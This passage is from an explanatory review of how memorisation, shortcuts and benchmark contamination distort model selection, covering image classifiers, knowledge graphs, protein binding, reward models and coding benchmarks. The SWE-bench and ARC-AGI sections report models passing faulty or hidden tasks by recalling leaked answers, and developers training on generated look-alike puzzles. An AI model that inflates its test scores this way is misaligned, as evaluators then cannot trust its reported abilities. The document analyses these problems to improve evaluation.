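The theory also predicts that a memorised example should help mainly with the few test examples that resemble it. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which including one memorised training example raised accuracy on one test example of the same class by at least 15 percentage points.

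| Dataset | Pairs found | Test examples affected | Share of test set | Affected by only one training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

They then removed all the training examples in these pairs from CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the 888 affected test pictures fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Accuracy on the whole test fell by 2.5 points, and the 888 pictures accounted for 2.4 of them. Nearly all the benefit of memorising was on test pictures that closely matched a training example, as the theory predicts.

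When a training picture raised accuracy on a test picture by more than 40 points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs. In these cases, the test rewards a model for recognising a picture it has practically seen before. But more than 80% of the effects were smaller, and most of those pairs showed similar but separate scenes.

Feldman and Zhang conclude that networks memorise because developers have, in effect, tuned training methods for the highest accuracy on long-tailed data with few wrong labels. If so, the metric shaped the design, and for a good reason. Methods that limit memorisation reduce accuracy. In experiments Feldman cites, differential privacy, which restricts how much any single example can affect the model, reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Such losses tend to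 be larger for groups with fewer training examples, so memorisation can help the cases that critics of accuracy worry about.

### Storing irrelevant details

A model can memorise a label without storing the picture it belongs to. But Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) prove in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that for some tasks, an accurate model must store nearly everything about many of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the answer.

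In one of their tasks, each example is a string of zeros and ones. Every subtype fixes the values at certain positions, and the rest are random. Say the strings have 1,000 positions and a subtype fixes 200 of them. A learner that has seen many strings of this subtype can work out which positions matter. A learner that has seen only one can't, but it can still recognise the subtype by comparing new strings with the whole of that one. A new string of the same subtype will match it at about 600 positions, and an unrelated string at about 500, give or take 16. This works well, but the learner has to store 800 irrelevant values along with the 200 useful ones.

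Brown and colleagues show that any learner close to the best possible accuracy must store information about its training data proportional to n × d, where n is the number of examples and d is the number of positions in each. The requirement falls as the learner gets more examples of each subtype. The proof assumes that subtypes are independent, which they call a significant simplification for language or images. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, likewise describes it as unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

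Accuracy does not measure the privacy risk of this storage. In experiments on artificial data, Brown and colleagues could reconstruct one-off training examples just by querying the trained model. In a medical dataset, those examples might be the records of patients with the most unusual conditions.

### Memorised mistakes and adversarial error

A learner that memorises every one-off example will also memorise some wrong labels. This often has little effect on test accuracy, a phenomenon researchers call benign overfitting. But it can greatly affect adversarial error, the share of inputs that someone could make the model get wrong by changing them slightly.

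*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) explains how a model can be accurate without being robust. Suppose the data form tight clusters, each with a single correct label. A model that fits the training data perfectly gives the wrong answer at every mislabelled training example. If each cluster contains at least one such example, anyone can cause an error on any input by moving it to the mislabelled point nearby. The model may still be right everywhere else, with a test error of practically zero.

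A small share of wrong labels can produce this situation. With 100 equally common clusters and 1% of labels wrong, Sanyal and colleagues' formula implies that about 76,000 training examples are enough for a 95% chance that every cluster contains a mislabelled one. More data makes the problem worse because it adds mislabelled points. How much an attacker needs to change an input depends on how tight the clusters are.

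Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on noisy copies of a handwritten 0 and a handwritten 1, with some of the training labels flipped. At one noise setting, test error stayed very close to zero over a range of flip rates while adversarial error rose sharply, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

Developers can train a network to resist small changes by including altered inputs in its training. Such networks do not memorise some mislabelled examples, but they also fail to memorise some rare examples with correct labels because, as Feldman explains, the two kinds look alike. A standard network classified 95.3% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 92.8% for one trained to resist small changes and 81.6% for one trained to resist larger changes. Developers who chose by accuracy would therefore reject the more robust networks, which score lower partly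 because they memorise less.

Wrong labels are only one cause of adversarial error, and Sanyal and colleagues found that removing them does not make a network robust. They also doubt that accuracy and robustness must conflict. Training on finer categories, such as kinds of animal instead of "animal", reduced adversarial error on CIFAR-100. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthened the theory but found in experiments that natural labelling mistakes do less harm than uniformly random ones. Wrong labels may therefore do less harm in practice than in studies that flip labels at random.

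### Shortcuts with memorised exceptions

Memorisation can also hide a model's reliance on a shortcut. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studies two image datasets with known shortcuts. In CelebA, the task is to say whether a celebrity is blond, and gender is a shortcut because few blond people in the dataset are men. In Waterbirds, the background is a shortcut because most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land.

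The researchers trained models of different sizes and gave the rare groups extra weight, so that each group counted equally. Larger models had better average accuracy but did worse on their worst group, the one where they made the most errors. On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst group, while networks large enough to fit every training example misclassified over 60%. On Waterbirds, small models misclassified at least 26.6% of their worst group, and large ones at least 42.4%.

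A small model cannot memorise all the exceptions, so the extra weight forces it to learn a feature that works for every group. A large model can rely on the shortcut and memorise the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend towards whichever solution requires less memorising. In one of their simulations, the shortcut fitted 90% of the 3,000 examples, so a model using it had to memorise the other 300. The genuine feature was noisier, so even the best rule based on it would get about 16% of examples wrong, leaving about 480 to memorise.

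By the same reasoning, discarding most of the common examples should help. If that leaves 300 examples that fit the shortcut and 300 that contradict it, a model that uses the shortcut still has to memorise 300, but one that uses the genuine feature has to memorise only about 95. Sagawa and colleagues tried this on CelebA, keeping 3.4% of the training data. A large network then had an average error of 11.1% and a worst-group error of 15.1%, both lower than those of the small network trained on all the data.

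Size alone is therefore not harmful. Without the extra weight for rare groups, models of every size did badly on the worst group. But using a large model and training it on all the data both improve average accuracy, so a developer who selects by average accuracy will tend to choose this combination, which did badly on the exceptions.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, isolated the role of memorisation in a simulated version of the cow problem, with camels on sand as the other class. The background matched the animal in 90% of training examples and was easier to learn. Without features that identified individual examples, the model learned the background first, then had to learn the animal to classify the exceptions correctly. When the researchers added random features that identified each example, the model used them to memorise the exceptions. It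 then had no training errors left to learn from, so it kept classifying new examples by their background.

In this simulation, ordinary accuracy would still have exposed the shortcut. A model that relies entirely on the background gets 90% on new data with the same proportions, while one that recognises the animal gets nearly 100%. On real datasets, the model that relies on a shortcut often has the higher ordinary accuracy. Bayat and colleagues compared standard training with their own method, which gives more weight to examples that a model gets wrong when they are left out of its training data. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

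| Dataset | Standard: average | Standard: worst group | New method: average | New method: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 72.6 | 90.4 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 95.6 | 47.2 | 92.4 | 90.5 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 82.4 | 67.9 | 79.4 | 74.6 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 83.1 | 69.5 | 84.3 | 74.0 |

On three of the four datasets, a developer choosing by average accuracy would pick standard training, which does worse on the worst-performing group. The metric is misspecified in these cases because the less robust model scores higher. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives a theoretical reason by proving that relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on in-distribution data. However, researchers use these four datasets because they contain strong shortcuts, so the results do not show how often developers face such a choice.

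### Why training leads to the shortcut

A shortcut may add useful information when the genuine feature is unclear, for example when a bird in a photo is half hidden. But networks also rely on shortcuts when the genuine feature is enough on its own. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) traces this to two kinds of imbalance in the training data, called geometric and statistical skews.

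The geometric skew concerns the size of a model's weights. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. With enough training, it approaches the solution that separates the classes by a fixed margin with the smallest weights. Nagarajan and colleagues found that separating more examples takes larger weights, so classifying every example by the genuine features takes larger weights than classifying only the few exceptions that way. The solution with the smallest weights therefore uses the shortcut for the common cases and adds a small correction for the exceptions.

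Let r be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. If the shortcut feature takes the values +1 and −1, and the margin is 1, the weight w on the shortcut satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

When exceptions are rare, r might be 0.04, which makes w at least 0.6. If the shortcut then points to the wrong class on a new example, the margin falls by 2w, or at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an example that the classifier had got right by a margin of 1. When there are nearly as many exceptions as common cases, r might be 0.9. Then w is at most 0.11, and the same reversal lowers the margin by at most 0.22.

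The statistical skew arises because developers stop training after a limited time. In the first updates, all examples affect the weights about equally. If 90% fit the shortcut and 10% contradict it, the shortcut's weight grows in proportion to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, compared with 1 for a feature that is always right. Later updates could correct this, but they shrink as the model's errors shrink. After t steps, the shortcut's relative influence declines only in proportion to 1/ln t, so halving it requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

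Nagarajan and colleagues tested this effect separately from the geometric one. They made two copies of each picture in a set, one that fitted an artificial shortcut and one that contradicted it, then duplicated the fitting copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates do not change the geometry, yet networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the shortcut, for both digits and CIFAR-10 pictures.

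### What reward models memorise

The combination of a shortcut and memorised exceptions also appears in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers in place of a human judge. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers, each marked with the one a person preferred, and then train the chatbot to get high scores from it. The reward model is therefore a metric itself, and its faults can shape the chatbot.

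Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, applied a version of Feldman's score to two datasets of about 58,000 and 137,000 pairs of answers. For each dataset, they trained a reward model on each of 25 subsets, so that each pair was included in the training data for 20 of the models and left out for five.

The reward models learned to score long answers and answers that complied with the request higher. They applied this pattern to new pairs even where it was wrong, and memorised the training pairs that contradicted it, such as those where people preferred a brief answer or a refusal. They also memorised features of how the researchers had collected the data. In one dataset, the strongest influence on memorisation was which of 21 language models had written each answer. In the other, the reward models memorised preferences from users who had joined in a particular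 recruitment round.

Much of the memorisation also involved pairs in which people had a strong preference. Verhoeven and colleagues think a good reward model would instead apply general rules to clear cases and memorise difficult ones. They suggest the training objective is responsible, because a model can reduce its loss by becoming more confident about pairs it already gets right.

The individual scores are imprecise because only five models were trained without each pair. The study also found associations, not causes. A smaller experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions. Verhoeven and colleagues warn that memorised quirks of a dataset can inflate a reward model's evaluation scores. They recommend testing on answers from language models, or preferences from user groups, that were entirely absent from training.

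### Adding coverage or replacing a rule

A photograph of a rare bird and one of a blond man in CelebA could have the same Feldman score, but memorising them has different effects. If nothing else in the training set reveals what the bird is, memorising it lets the model recognise others like it. For the blond man, the training set did contain a usable rule, which was to look at the hair. Memorising his photograph let the model label it correctly without that rule, so training no longer pushed the model to learn it.

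The difference shows up on new examples of the same kind. In Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 experiment, including the memorised examples in training raised accuracy on the matching test pictures by 27 points. Sagawa and colleagues' large networks classified every blond man in the training set correctly but misclassified most new ones. Average accuracy rewards the extra coverage, but failing to learn a rule that covers the exceptions hardly lowers it if they are rare in the test set.

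Language models may need both rules and memory. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) cites earlier studies that link memorisation to worse performance on new problems in logic, mathematics and coding, where general rules exist. But many facts, such as the date of a battle, don't follow from a rule, so a model has to memorise them. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorisation can also help with new cases, because models can combine rare examples they have memorised.

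A developer therefore cannot make a model more robust simply by choosing the candidate that memorises least. Feldman and Zhang warn that limiting memorisation, for instance by compressing the model, will harm under-represented groups most. In Bayat and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds, however, less memorisation went with better results for the worst-performing group, because the model had learned a rule that applied to that group.

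## Benchmarks whose answers can be remembered

Researchers speak of contamination, or train–test leakage, when a model's training data contains test questions or answers, exact or reworded. Memorisation can be useful, since remembering a photograph of a rare bird can help a model recognise others of the same species. But memorising a test question inflates the model's score on that test and may do nothing else. Whether this also leads developers to choose the wrong model depends on how the same leak affects the other candidates' scores.

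### How recall changes a ranking

Suppose that a share c of the test questions has leaked into a model's training data. The model recalls the answer to a leaked question with probability m, and otherwise answers correctly with probability a. If the leaked questions are as hard as the rest, its expected score is

a + c × m × (1 − a)

A model that answers 62% of new questions correctly scores 72.3% on a benchmark if 30% of the questions leaked into its training data and it has a 90% chance of recalling each leaked answer. It then ranks above a model that scores 70% with no leaked questions in its training data, although it is eight points worse on new questions.

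If both models had trained on the leaked questions and recalled them equally well, the better one would still have scored higher, at 78.1%. A leak that helps every model in the same way inflates their scores and narrows the gaps between them, but does not change their ranking. Contamination changes which model is chosen only when the models differ in how much of the test they trained on or in how well their design exploits it.

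### Four kinds of leak

A useful baseline is a system that can only recall its training data, such as a lookup table. It correctly answers every test question that appears word for word in that data. If 30% of the questions on a four-choice test had leaked, it would score 47.5% on average by guessing the rest at random. Developers can detect exact copies by searching the training data for long strings of words from the test. Some benchmark designers add a canary string to their files, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find those files and exclude them from the training data.

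When a dataset contains clusters of similar examples, a random split often puts near copies of test examples in the training set. If 80% of the examples go into the training set, there is about an 80% chance that a test example's only near copy is among them. With four near copies, the chance that at least one is in the training set is 99.8%. A lookup table will then do well if near copies tend to share answers. Researchers can detect this leak by measuring how similar each test example is to its nearest training example, and can prevent it by keeping each cluster on one side of the split.

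A search for exact strings misses reworded copies of benchmark questions in training data. A system that answers by recall would have to guess if it matched only words, but if it matched meanings, it would score as highly with reworded copies as with exact ones. Detection therefore also has to compare meanings. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) combined such detection methods with training experiments, using Olmo 3, a language model whose training data is public. The paper uses "shallow generalization" to mean gains on a benchmark that come from training on examples typical of it.

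Researchers can also compare a model's results on the test questions that most and least resemble its training data. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the two groups on two coding benchmarks. Memorisation may not explain the whole gap, since common kinds of problem are probably easier as well as more likely to resemble something in the training data.

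The last kind of leak involves no test questions. Suppose a benchmark's hidden puzzles come from 100,000 equally common types, and a system can solve a puzzle only if it has trained on one of the same type. Training on 1,000 public puzzles would let it solve about 1% of the hidden ones. If the developer generated a million more puzzles at random and trained the system on them, it would solve over 99.9%. Researchers would find no leaked questions, so they would have to test the system on new types of puzzle or look for indirect signs.

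### Facts stored in both directions

A knowledge graph is a database of facts stored as triples, such as (Beethoven, profession, composer). These databases have many gaps, so researchers build models that fill in a missing entry by ranking the possible answers. For years the standard test was FB15k, a set of triples from the Freebase database about 14,951 people, places and things.

Freebase stored many facts twice, once in each direction, for example as a person's nationality and as an entry in the list of people with that nationality. In FB15k, one version often ended up in the training set and the other in the test set. Toutanova and Chen were the first to report this, in their 2015 paper *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference*. They found that for 80.9% of test triples, some training triple linked the same two entries. A simple model that used these direct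 links, along with how often each entry occurred with each relation, put the right answer in its top ten 87.0% of the time, compared with 79.7% for the best learned model they tested.

Dettmers and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, went further and wrote a program that only reversed triples. It looked for pairs of relations that were almost always inverses in the training data. Given a test question, it looked up the reversed fact, and if it found none, it ranked the answer at random. The table shows the percentage of questions for which this program and three learned models, including Dettmers and colleagues' own ConvE, ranked the right answer first or in the top ten.

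| | FB15k: first | FB15k: top ten | FB15k-237: first | FB15k-237: top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal program | 65.8 | 66.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| DistMult | 54.6 | 82.4 | 15.5 | 41.9 |
| ComplEx | 59.9 | 84.0 | 15.8 | 42.8 |
| ConvE | 55.8 | 83.1 | 23.7 | 50.1 |

On FB15k, the reversal program beat all three learned models at ranking the right answer first. It lost on the top-ten measure because it had no useful guesses for the third of the questions it couldn't answer, while the learned models could still produce reasonable ones.

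Toutanova and Chen built FB15k-237 to replace FB15k. They took the 401 most frequent relations, looked for pairs that were duplicates or inverses (with at least 97% of their entries in common), and kept only one relation from each pair, which left 237. They also deleted any validation or test triple whose two entities had a direct link in the training set. After these changes, the reversal program no longer works.

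The order of the learned models changed too. ConvE was slightly behind ComplEx on FB15k but well ahead of it on FB15k-237. Akrami, Saeef and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, found a larger reversal. On FB15k, ComplEx put the right answer in the top ten 83.2% of the time, compared with 62.4% for TransE, an older and simpler design. On FB15k-237, ComplEx did so 42.3% of the time and TransE 47.5%. Much of ComplEx's lead on FB15k came from facts that the training set already contained in another form, so a researcher choosing by that benchmark would have overestimated how much ComplEx improved on TransE.

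FB15k-237 also has fewer relations and just over half as many training triples, which could account for some of the change. But Akrami and colleagues found a similar problem within FB15k itself. Only 106 of its 1,100 test relations were free of reversals, duplicates and a third kind of redundancy, in which nearly every possible pairing is true. They scored ConvE by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, where 1 is perfect. ConvE scored 0.72 on the reversed relations and 0.444 on the 106 clean ones.

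Toutanova and Chen acknowledge that a real database might contain some of the direct links they deleted, so FB15k-237 may be harder than real use. Akrami and colleagues reply that, at least for reversed facts, the situation in FB15k never arises in practice, because nobody needs to predict a fact that the database already holds in reverse. Some later designs were still real improvements. TuckER, one of TransE's successors, had the best average reciprocal rank on FB15k-237, though its score was only 0.355, down from 0.79 on FB15k.

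### Proteins with close relatives

Drug designers want to predict how tightly a small molecule, called a ligand, will bind to a protein. Researchers typically train models for this on PDBbind, a database of protein–ligand complexes with measured binding strengths, and test them on a benchmark such as CASF2016, which has 285 complexes. *ATOM3D* (2020), a set of machine-learning tasks on molecules, noted that every protein in the CASF test set is at least 90% identical to several in the training set.

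In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) compared every test complex with every training complex by the protein's structure, the ligand's chemistry, the ligand's position and the binding strength. They found nearly 600 close matches, involving 49% of the test complexes. A program that averaged the binding strengths of the five most similar training complexes achieved a correlation of 0.716 with the measured values, competitive with some published neural networks.

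Graber and colleagues then made a cleaner training set, PDBbind CleanSplit. They removed the complexes that resembled a test complex, about 4% of the training data, and another 7.8% that were near copies of other training complexes. Of the leading models, they could retrain only Pafnucy and GenScore on it, because the others were missing code, instructions or data. The table shows errors on CASF2016 for Pafnucy, the lookup program and the researchers' own model, GEMS. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a prediction is off by a factor of ten.

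| | Trained on PDBbind | Trained on CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup of five similar complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Pafnucy | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| GEMS without protein data | 1.424 | 1.572 |

Pafnucy's typical error grew from about elevenfold with the original training data, the lowest of any model tested on all of CASF2016, to about thirtyfold with CleanSplit. It fell behind GenScore, which lost much less accuracy and had an error of 1.362 log units (about 23-fold). The leak had therefore hidden which of the two designs coped better with unfamiliar complexes. GEMS did best, but Graber and colleagues had reworked its design after disappointing early results on CleanSplit, while they ran the other models with the original instructions or default settings.

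The last row of the table shows that GEMS beat the lookup program even without any information about the protein. Those predictions had little to do with binding, because GEMS was estimating how tightly a protein and a ligand bind from a description of the ligand alone.

Graber and colleagues also looked separately at 144 test complexes that never had a close match in PDBbind. The version of GEMS trained on all of PDBbind had a lower error than the CleanSplit version on the full benchmark (1.223 against 1.308) but a higher error on these 144 complexes (1.483 against 1.367). Its lead came entirely from the other 141 complexes, where these figures imply an error of about 0.88 against 1.24. A developer choosing by the full benchmark would have kept the version that was worse on unfamiliar complexes, the kind drug designers need predictions for.

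The leak also affected a design decision. Graber and colleagues tried giving GEMS extra features from language models trained on proteins and molecules. With the original data, GEMS did best on the benchmark without these features. With CleanSplit, the features improved both the validation and the benchmark results.

*Leak Proof PDBBind* (2023) had already divided the same database so that training and test complexes had little in common, and added a second test set from measurements deposited after 2020. Its retrained models differed considerably in how well they performed on proteins unlike any in the training data. Kaminow, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Physical priors improve performance of structure-based binding affinity models*, cite several outside evaluations that found leakage in the developers' own tests of cofolding models, newer systems that predict the structure of a protein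 and its ligand together.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software problems. Each task comes from one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, and succeeds if its changed code passes tests it cannot see. Some tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of them and kept 500, which it published in August 2024 as a more reliable version in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*.

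OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified 18 months later. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination. Engineers had re-examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features it had left out.

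That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task would score 83.6%, and could score higher only by guessing or recalling what the faulty tests required. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to improve through better programming alone.

GPT-5.2 showed signs of relying on remembered information. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that this setting had appeared around version 4.1 of the software, which is in the published release notes.

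OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the correct fix and tried to get each model to reveal it, while another model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's ID alone.

This is strong evidence that the tasks, or pages about them, were in the training data. But OpenAI did not estimate how many points each model had gained from this. Since all three models showed signs of contamination, the audit does not show whether the ranking was wrong or only the scores.

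OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, it has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI had questioned models about the benchmark and found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model could recite a complete fix. In eight months, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automated review with human supervision counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers counted 249. Even on the lower count, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. The automated review found only about 30 tasks whose main fault was lenient tests, so the model must also have passed some with unfair tests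 or instructions. It may have recalled those answers or guessed them from the conventions of the surrounding code.

No public benchmark has clearly replaced SWE-bench. OpenAI has called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write from scratch. Ganhotra notes that companies now also publish scores on internal benchmarks that outsiders cannot check. Ganhotra also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic still report SWE-bench results but have added footnotes about memorisation.

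### Reworded questions in an open model

A developer can contaminate a model with test questions by accident. In July 2026, a German consortium released the language model Soofi S and published details of its training data. Part of that data was meant to be reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks, to teach the model the usual test formats. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S* (2026) reports that outsiders also found reworded test questions from GPQA, a difficult science benchmark, in English and in machine-translated German. Some came from GPQA Diamond, a widely used subset. The developers traced the error to the way GPQA is laid out on the website that hosts it.

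The revised version of *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) leaves GPQA out of the model's average scores. A search for the exact English questions would probably have missed the translated ones. Outsiders could find the contamination because the consortium had disclosed its training data, which most developers don't do. Companies that keep their data secret may have made similar mistakes without anyone noticing, so known cases of contamination are weak evidence of which models are most contaminated.

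### Hidden questions

Keeping the test questions secret should prevent exact and reworded copies, as long as nobody leaks the questions and the organisers limit how often developers can consult the scores. It does not prevent near copies if the hidden questions come from the same source as the public ones, as the PDBbind case shows.

Nor does it stop developers from training on huge numbers of similar tasks. The ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles in which a solver has to work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. Their designers kept the official test puzzles private and made each puzzle different from the others. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, now believes that the leading models got round these precautions, whether or not their developers meant them to. It describes how this could work:

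1. A model generates new puzzles like the public ones.
2. It tries to solve them, and a program checks the answers.
3. Developers train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
4. They repeat the process, possibly for millions of puzzles, until most hidden puzzles resemble something in the training data.

The method needs models that can already reason a little beyond their training examples, so it would not have worked with earlier models. At least one team has openly used generated puzzles. That team won the 2025 ARC competition with 24% on the private test, using a small model that it also trained further during the test.

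For the leading commercial models, the evidence is indirect. Models receive ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor any colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching ARC's colour code. ARC puzzles must therefore have been well represented in its training data. But the puzzles are public and much discussed, so this does not establish that Google generated millions more, or that Gemini's score depended on them.

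Whether such training is a fault is also debatable. A model that has practised on a million realistic software bugs may be very good at fixing bugs, and a company that needs bugs fixed has no reason to object. ARC's designers object because they want to measure how well a system copes with something new. They recommend that private tests differ in kind from anything public. For ARC-AGI-3, which uses small interactive games instead of grid puzzles, they also check that the games differ from each other. Two games are probably too similar if one program that solves both is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

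Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined whether private tests stay useful longer than public ones. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are at or near the highest achieved and too close together to separate the models. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks they studied, 29 were saturated, and they found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. They conclude that designers should not rely on secrecy alone.

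Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to support much of a conclusion. Even if none of the four had been saturated, the result would have missed the usual 5% threshold for significance, because it would happen by chance about 6% of the time if privacy made no difference. The study also looked at each benchmark only once and did not measure how fast the scores converged.

Their measure of saturation is rather generous as well. It compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in their scores:

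saturation = exp(−(gap / standard error of the gap)²)

A value of 0.7 or more counts as saturated. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of questions, so a benchmark with 10,000 questions is treated as if it had 100. If the best models score about 90%, that benchmark counts as saturated when the top five are within 2.5 points of each other, even though a gap that size is easy to detect with 10,000 questions. The formula also helps explain why the study found less saturation in larger benchmarks, since more questions mean a smaller standard error.

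Even a perfect measure of saturation could not detect contamination, because scores also converge near the top when models have really learned the task, as Akhtar and colleagues point out. Hiding the questions would not prevent this kind of saturation. If private and public benchmarks do saturate equally often, secrecy may be failing to stop models from exploiting the private ones, or most of the progress on both may be real.

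Newer questions can help distinguish these explanations. Ganhotra describes LiveCodeBench, which collects coding problems by date so that researchers can test a model on problems published after its training data was gathered. A model that does much worse on the newer problems than on older ones of equal difficulty was probably recalling some of the older answers.

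## Does higher accuracy mean more robustness?

If the models that scored highest on in-distribution (ID) data also did best on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, developers could safely choose models by ID accuracy, even among models that take shortcuts. Some researchers have compared thousands of models and found that ID and OOD accuracy usually rise together. Others have found datasets, and large parts of datasets, where one falls as the other rises.

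### Accuracy on the line

The main evidence that accuracy and robustness rise together comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained more than 3,000 models, from neural networks to older methods such as logistic regression, and measured each model's accuracy on in-distribution (ID) data and on shifted data. When they applied a probit transform to both accuracies and plotted one against the other, the points lay close to a straight line for many kinds of shift.

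Accuracy stops at 100%, so two accuracies can follow a straight line only over a limited range. The probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, removes that limit by converting an accuracy into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The step from 98% to 99% becomes about ten times as long as the step from 60% to 61%. The line is then

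Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + offset

Recht and colleagues explain their retest results by proposing that every new image was harder by the same amount. Plotting accuracy on the new images against accuracy on the original ones would then give a line with a slope of 1 and a negative offset.

The table shows how well such lines fit. R² is the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. Pretrained models were first trained on another dataset, here ImageNet.

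| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Recht and colleagues' new images | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | Recht and colleagues' new images | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Worst region, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
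| Wildlife cameras, other models | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a network's size, training settings, training length or amount of training data generally changed its accuracy on the original and shifted test sets together, keeping it on the same line. For several shifts, nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by finding the most similar training images, were also on that line. On those shifts, a method that mostly memorises was about as robust as its accuracy predicted.

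### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory. Suppose there are two classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of points in d dimensions, with centres at μ and −μ and a spread of σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has

Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

Now let the shift move the centres to ±(αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a random direction, and multiply the spread by γ. The same classifier has

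Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + β θ·Δ / (γσ‖θ‖)

The first term puts every classifier on one line with a slope of α/γ. The second varies between classifiers, but it shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of dimensions d grows, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to any fixed one. In a simulation with 100,000 dimensions and a slope of 0.7, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other non-linear methods, which the proof does not cover, also followed the line.

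The theory requires the shift to be unrelated to what the models have learned, and a shortcut violates this condition. If many models detect pneumonia partly by a hospital's metal token, and the new hospital uses no tokens, the shift removes the very feature that distinguishes those models from sounder ones.

Miller and colleagues also report exceptions. For CIFAR-10 images with random noise added, R² was only 0.44, though it rose to 0.93 when the noise varied in the same pattern as the images. The linear fit failed completely on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, where models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from a new hospital.

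### Effective robustness

A model can lie exactly on the line and still lose a lot of accuracy on shifted data. To find out whether a training method makes models more robust than their in-distribution accuracy predicts, researchers measure effective robustness, a term Miller and colleagues take from Taori and colleagues. It is a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy the line predicts. If the line predicts 70% and the model gets 74%, its effective robustness is 4 percentage points.

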